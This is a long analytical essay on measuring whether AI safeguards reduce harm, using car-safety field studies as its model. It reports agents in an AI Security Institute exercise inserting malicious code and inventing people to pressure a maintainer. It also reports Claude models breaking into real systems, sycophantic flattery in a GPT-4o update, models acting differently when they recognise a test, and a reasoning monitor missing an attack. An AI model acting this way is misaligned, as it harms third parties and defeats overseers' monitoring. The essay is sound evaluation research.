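|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 350 | 35 million | 350 million | 35 billion |
| 40% | 80 | 8 million | 80 million | 8 billion |
| 70% | 23 | 2.3 million | 23 million | 2.3 billion |

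A popular product could supply enough sessions to measure the first of these rates, but hardly any company could supply enough to measure the last. Researchers could count a milder, more common event of the same kind, as Dang did by using police-reported crashes as well as fatal ones. But a safeguard might prevent many minor incidents and do little to prevent serious ones, like antilock brakes.

The arithmetic also assumes that harmful events are independent. Khlaaf objects to applying failure rates to software at all. Hardware parts can fail at random, but a software failure has a fixed cause that only a design change can remove, so counting failures as if they were random doesn't show what is wrong with the design. A field study can still measure how often harm occurs, because users encounter a fault's triggering conditions at different times, just as drivers with ESC, which also contains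 software, meet icy bends unpredictably.

But one fault can cause several harmful actions. If they came in bursts of five, each within a single account, 80 actions would be only 16 independent events. The study would then need about 400 actions, or 40 million sessions per group.

A company might instead report that it has seen no unauthorised actions since it introduced the safeguard. If the true rate is p per session, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is about e^(−pn). It falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence the rate is below roughly 3/n. After a million sessions without an event, the rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If the rate was 1 per million before the safeguard, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no events in a million sessions even if the safeguard had no effect.

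### How competing carmakers pool their data

When one company has too few events, several can combine theirs. American carmakers do this through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, it began in 2018 on the model of a similar programme in aviation. Membership is voluntary, and the US Department of Transportation pays for the partnership. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it, keeps the data and leads the analysis. Members share their data on the understanding that MITRE will keep it secure and report it only in aggregate.

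For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine carmakers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these lists with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the carmakers' vehicles had been in crashes. The PARTS members had agreed on which crashes were relevant to each device, but the states record crashes differently. Most give the point of impact as a position on a clock face, while others use phrases such as "right rear bumper", so MITRE converted all the descriptions to one system.

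The November 2025 study contains the partnership's latest estimates for automatic emergency braking. It used vehicles that had been rear-ended as the control group.

| Crashes in which the vehicle hit another from behind | Estimated reduction | 95% interval | Crashes with automatic braking | Crashes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7 | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8 | 8,375 | 37,663 |
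| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9 | 1,064 | 4,680 |

These intervals are much narrower than those in the early ESC studies, although they account only for random variation. The reduction is smallest for the most severe crashes. PARTS suggests that these may involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the system was not designed to handle. The partnership also published less favorable results. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant injury crashes by only 8.5 percent, and lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect.

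In its earlier check of the method against real mileage, MITRE estimated that automatic braking reduced the relevant crashes by 50 percent per mile, compared with 48 percent when it used control crashes instead of mileage. Cars with automatic braking were also hit from behind 6 percent less often per mile (interval 1 to 10 percent). If that difference is real, correcting for it raises the control-crash estimate to 51 percent (1 − 0.52 × 0.94), which is close to the per-mile estimate.

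MITRE estimated a car's mileage on a given date from odometer readings taken before and after that date, without records of individual trips. The estimates were generally off by less than 500 miles, even when the readings were up to two years apart. AI companies could similarly share monthly totals of sessions with and without a safeguard, so analysts could measure use without seeing anyone's conversations.

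The partnership keeps measuring as automatic braking spreads. It estimated that the system prevented 45.5 percent of relevant crashes for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. Few recent cars lack the system, and newer cars crash less in general, so the analysts subtracted a correction for model years from 2020 on to avoid crediting automatic braking with other improvements. An AI company could avoid this problem by keeping a small random group of accounts on the older version for as long as it could justify doing so.

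PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for conditions in which automatic braking may work less well. Cars with the system made up a larger share than expected of those that hit another vehicle on curves, on snow and ice, or with an older driver. These are associations, not new estimates of effectiveness, but they suggest where carmakers could look for weaknesses.

PARTS is a weaker model in other respects. Its records show whether a car had a device when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had switched it off. An AI study should record whether the safeguard was active in each session. PARTS also combines results from different carmakers, which can hide a poor system from one of them. One carmaker can block a study because the partnership acts only when all members agree. Because MITRE protects the vehicle records, outsiders can't rerun the analysis as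 they can with analyses of NHTSA's public data on fatal crashes.

An AI version of PARTS would need stronger guarantees of independence. In PARTS, carmakers supply the equipment lists but police supply the crash records, so a carmaker can't leave out its own failures. An AI company would usually hold both kinds of record, so outside analysts would need access to a random sample of the original logs, not just the incidents the company selected.

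### What AI researchers have proposed

Recent proposals for monitoring AI systems in use would meet some of these requirements. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November 2025 update to a summary of research for governments, describes checks at several points, including on the reasoning steps that some systems write out before they answer. According to the update, logs and incident reports also provide data on how often incidents happen and what they are like. These data would supply the count of harms, but showing that a safeguard reduced those harms also requires a comparison group.

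The public collections of AI incidents can't supply the count. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor collects news headlines from around the world. Both gather separate incidents from many systems. Neither records how often people used those systems without trouble, so a rise in reported incidents could reflect more use, more harm per use or more press coverage.

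The same paper discusses Clio, which Anthropic developed to group conversations with its Claude models by topic. Clio covers one company's product and draws on actual use, but Anthropic designed it to discover unexpected patterns, not to test a prediction about a particular harm. The paper proposes collecting reports from individual users and analysing them together, which could reveal harms that a company's detector misses. People who report harms are not a random sample of users, but this would matter less in a randomised study if both groups were equally likely to report a harm when it occurred.

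Pooling data also requires companies to count incidents the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations differ in how they define, categorise, monitor and report AI incidents, making them hard to compare. It identifies the lack of robust monitoring procedures and reporting templates as the central problem. For the agent study, companies would have to agree on whether an action counts as unauthorised if the user never forbade it, and whether ten deleted files are one incident or ten. Otherwise, one company could report ten times as many incidents as another for the same behaviour.

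*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined cases in the AI Incident Database from 2020 to 2026 for signs that companies had monitored their systems. In 77.1 percent of the cases, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act describes, though some of these companies may have monitored their systems without publishing anything. Compliance with the Act's provisions was 87.5 percent for incidents that companies detected through internal monitoring and 5.3 percent for those that outsiders detected. This comparison is partly circular, because detecting an incident through internal monitoring is itself evidence of monitoring.

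Among AI products, driverless cars allow the evaluations most like those of ESC. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, place such evaluations in the tradition of those for seat belts, air bags and ESC. They worked for Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, so researchers outside the company would need to confirm their work. Because a driverless car has no version without the driving system, researchers have to compare it with human drivers. MITRE warns that driverless cars and human drivers have different thresholds for reporting a crash, and that driverless cars operate only under limited conditions. Even a fair comparison would show only whether the whole system crashes less than people do. To measure the effect of one safety method within that system, the company would have to run otherwise identical cars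 with and without it.

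## How close does the evidence on deployed AI safeguards come?

AI developers have adopted safeguards faster than anyone has measured whether they reduce harm. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with a policy for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. It also says that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain, and that developers often apply them inconsistently.

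The full February 2026 report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) shows that some safeguards are much more common than others. Developers commonly publish acceptable-use rules and frequently disable accounts they find being used for crime. But for monitoring the wider AI industry, such as tracking who holds which models and hardware, the report cites only discussion in the research literature. It also identifies no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

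The November update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The update gives no number for "few". Some organisations may run such checks without reporting them, but organisations that volunteer for the scheme are probably more careful than average.

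### ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people who show signs of mental distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that, in live use, answers falling short of the company's standards became 65 to 80 percent less frequent than with the version of 15 August.

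OpenAI measured the model's performance against its own standards. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used the guides to train the model and track its performance. It also ran an automated test on difficult conversations and had clinicians rate more than 1,800 answers. The table gives the reduction in unsatisfactory answers by each measure. The figures for the automated test are calculated from the scores OpenAI published (for example, a rise from 27 to 92 percent satisfactory is a fall from 73 to 8 percent unsatisfactory).

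| Type of conversation | Live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The new model did better on all three measures, but the size of the improvement varied. The clinicians, the most independent judges, found the smallest reductions. The comparison is rough because the conversations and the older models differed. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller.

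The live figure is the most relevant and the hardest to check. OpenAI gives no counts or interval for it, and the conversations in question are very rare: about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, then in a million messages it would flag 90 of the 100 relevant ones and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. A small change in the detector could therefore change the result considerably, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers.

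OpenAI had also recently expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it attributes the 65 percent reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of either. Page and Cuny had the same difficulty separating effects in their work on the Renault Laguna.

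The biggest difference from the ESC studies is that OpenAI counted unsatisfactory answers rather than people who came to harm, which is like counting skids rather than crashes. The figure is fairly good evidence that the model's answers changed as OpenAI intended, but weak evidence about what happened to users. Fewer unsatisfactory answers probably mean less harm, though the figure can't show how much less.

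The company's next report has less field evidence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that carries short notes about earlier warning signs into later conversations. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives neither the starting levels nor a figure from live use. If the 50 percent is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 40 to 60 percent, which would remove a third of the failures, or from 60 to 90 percent, which would remove three-quarters.

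### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days. The sycophantic model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

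The update was a product change, but it went through the kinds of checks that companies also use for safeguards. Results were generally good on prepared problems and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it.

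An A/B test is close to the randomised study in the previous section, but this one gave the wrong answer because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Random assignment can't correct for measuring the wrong outcome. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients with equivalent conditions spend far less on healthcare, so the model underestimated their needs.

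The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early explanation OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Field evidence revealed the problem quickly in this case. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The extra run-off-road crashes with antilock brakes, by contrast, took years of crash data to detect. Sycophancy was easy to notice because it could appear in any ordinary conversation. Nobody would have noticed over a weekend if an update had made a one-in-a-million harm 10 percent more common.

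### Ten failures reduced on benchmarks

The best-controlled recent evidence comes entirely from tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

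For each failure, the agents repeatedly trained a small open model for about half an hour and checked its score on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had not seen, on larger models, and in simulated conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the failure. For all ten failures, the top method improved on the untrained model's score on the unseen benchmark. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all the simulated conversations.

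This design avoids most of the confounders in the ESC studies. The trained and untrained models start out identical, whereas cars with ESC may also have had more careful buyers or other design changes. The unseen benchmark was needed because the improvement did not carry over to other tests when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

The methods may have reduced the models' abilities, but the study was too small to measure any loss well. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The check for lost abilities could rule out only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, so a smaller but still noticeable decline remains possible.

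Anthropic highlighted that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution that the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and that the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The comparison also tests who finds better training methods, not how much harm those methods prevent.

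One experiment came closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 65 percent in the simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. But nobody used the experimental model for ordinary work. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Their results are good evidence that the methods change behaviour in tests, just as NHTSA's track results were good evidence of how antilock brakes performed in tests.

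### Incidents without a comparison group

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* describing 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took harmful action against real people or organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
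|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The 8 percent rate (10 of 122 runs) is not an estimate of how often agents do such things in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The difference between Mythos 5 (21 percent of runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3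 percent) is therefore less certain than it appears.

The 19 actions show that the danger is real, much as the magazine's rollover did for the Mercedes A-Class. But AISI ran no comparable exercise with the filters on, so the count can't show how many of those actions the filters would have stopped.

A later assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

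Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, which is of little use because most of the transcripts came from work in which such a break-in could hardly have happened. Including them is like counting parked cars in a crash rate. The search may also have missed cases. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. The larger search found all four known incidents again, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6 percent chance of finding all four.

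Anthropic then tested whether safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Sferco, Page and colleagues relied on much the same kind of judgement before there were crash counts for ESC. Such judgement is useful evidence, but it can't show what a model would have tried after the filter blocked it.

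Anthropic also recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement and has some experimental support for this, but the newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in other ways. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

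### Problems that more data could fix

Some of the gap between this evidence and the ESC studies comes from how companies release models and share records, and the companies could close much of it.

AI models change often and in many ways at once. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, whereas Kahane could study ESC using 18 years of fatal crash data. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on advanced AI partly to this pace of change. But a popular AI product also produces data much faster than cars do. The study in the previous section needed 16 million sessions to detect a 40 percent reduction in a harm that occurs once per 100,000 sessions. A product with 500 million users who each have one session a week would produce that many sessions in less than six hours.

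For a harm that occurs once per 100 million sessions, the same study would take 32 weeks. At the rate GPT-4o was updated, the company would release about three major updates in that time. It could keep two versions fixed for the study, but by the end most people would no longer be using the model it had studied.

In a balanced experiment, detecting an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many events as detecting an equally large effect of one change. Companies could collect that many events for common problems such as sycophancy. For rare harms, they would do better to test the finished update as a whole, even though they won't know which part caused any change in harm.

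Developers also hold most of the records, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 report, notes that they often keep key information proprietary. AI records need not be harder to access than crash records. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can let outsiders see its transcripts, although a review that begins after an incident is much less useful for measuring a safeguard than regular access would be.

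Researchers with access to transcripts could see that ChatGPT gave a suicidal person a poor answer, but usually not what the person did next. Finding out would require surveys or health records, with the users' consent. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, may have no logs at all. According to the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A study of closed products would miss the people who use open models, including those who chose one because they could remove its safeguards.

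### Problems that more data could not fix

Researchers could measure the effect of ESC on deaths because many people were already dying in skids. Some AI safeguards are meant to prevent events that may never have happened. In 2025, three developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. If no attack with such a weapon has occurred, the developers cannot measure a reduction in attacks, however many conversations they record.

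A developer can count earlier steps instead, such as dangerous requests that the model answered. This would at least show whether a filter works on real requests. But most of those requests may come from people who are curious or testing the system, and a filter that stops them might not stop the few who could build a weapon.

Developers also rely on several layers of protection. If each of three layers stops 90 percent of attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If the attempts that get past one layer also get past the other two, one in ten gets through. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities and then ignore the risk. Testing all the layers together is better than multiplying their separate failure rates, but it covers only the attacks that testers think of.

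For harms of this kind, people have to decide on safeguards without field evidence. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues calls this an evidence dilemma, since acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. While regulators waited for crash studies of ESC, people kept dying in skids at about the usual rate, which was a serious but familiar harm. Nobody knows how much harm a similar wait would allow from biological weapons.

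Attackers also adapt to AI safeguards, whereas skids don't adapt to stability control. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, developers' own figures show that attackers who had ten attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads) succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 percent chance of success. A safeguard that halved this chance would reduce success within ten attempts from 50 to 29 percent, but an attacker who made twenty attempts would still succeed about 50 percent of the time.

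Drivers also adapt to safety equipment. The Munich taxi drivers paid less attention when they had antilock brakes, but they weren't trying to defeat the brakes. Attackers do look for gaps in a filter, and one who finds a gap can publish it for others to use. Continuous measurement would reflect the attackers' progress so far, so it could show how well a safeguard works this month. It could not give a figure that holds for years, whereas Kahane's estimates for ESC roughly held for years.

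Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The 2026 report finds that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The same problem arose in Anthropic's simulation, where the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network. Repeating the test would only measure their behaviour in tests more precisely.

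Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, provided the detector doesn't rely on the model's own account of what is happening. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning as it works. When Anthropic ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it did not flag the attack, because Mythos 5 had written that the systems it was attacking were simulated.
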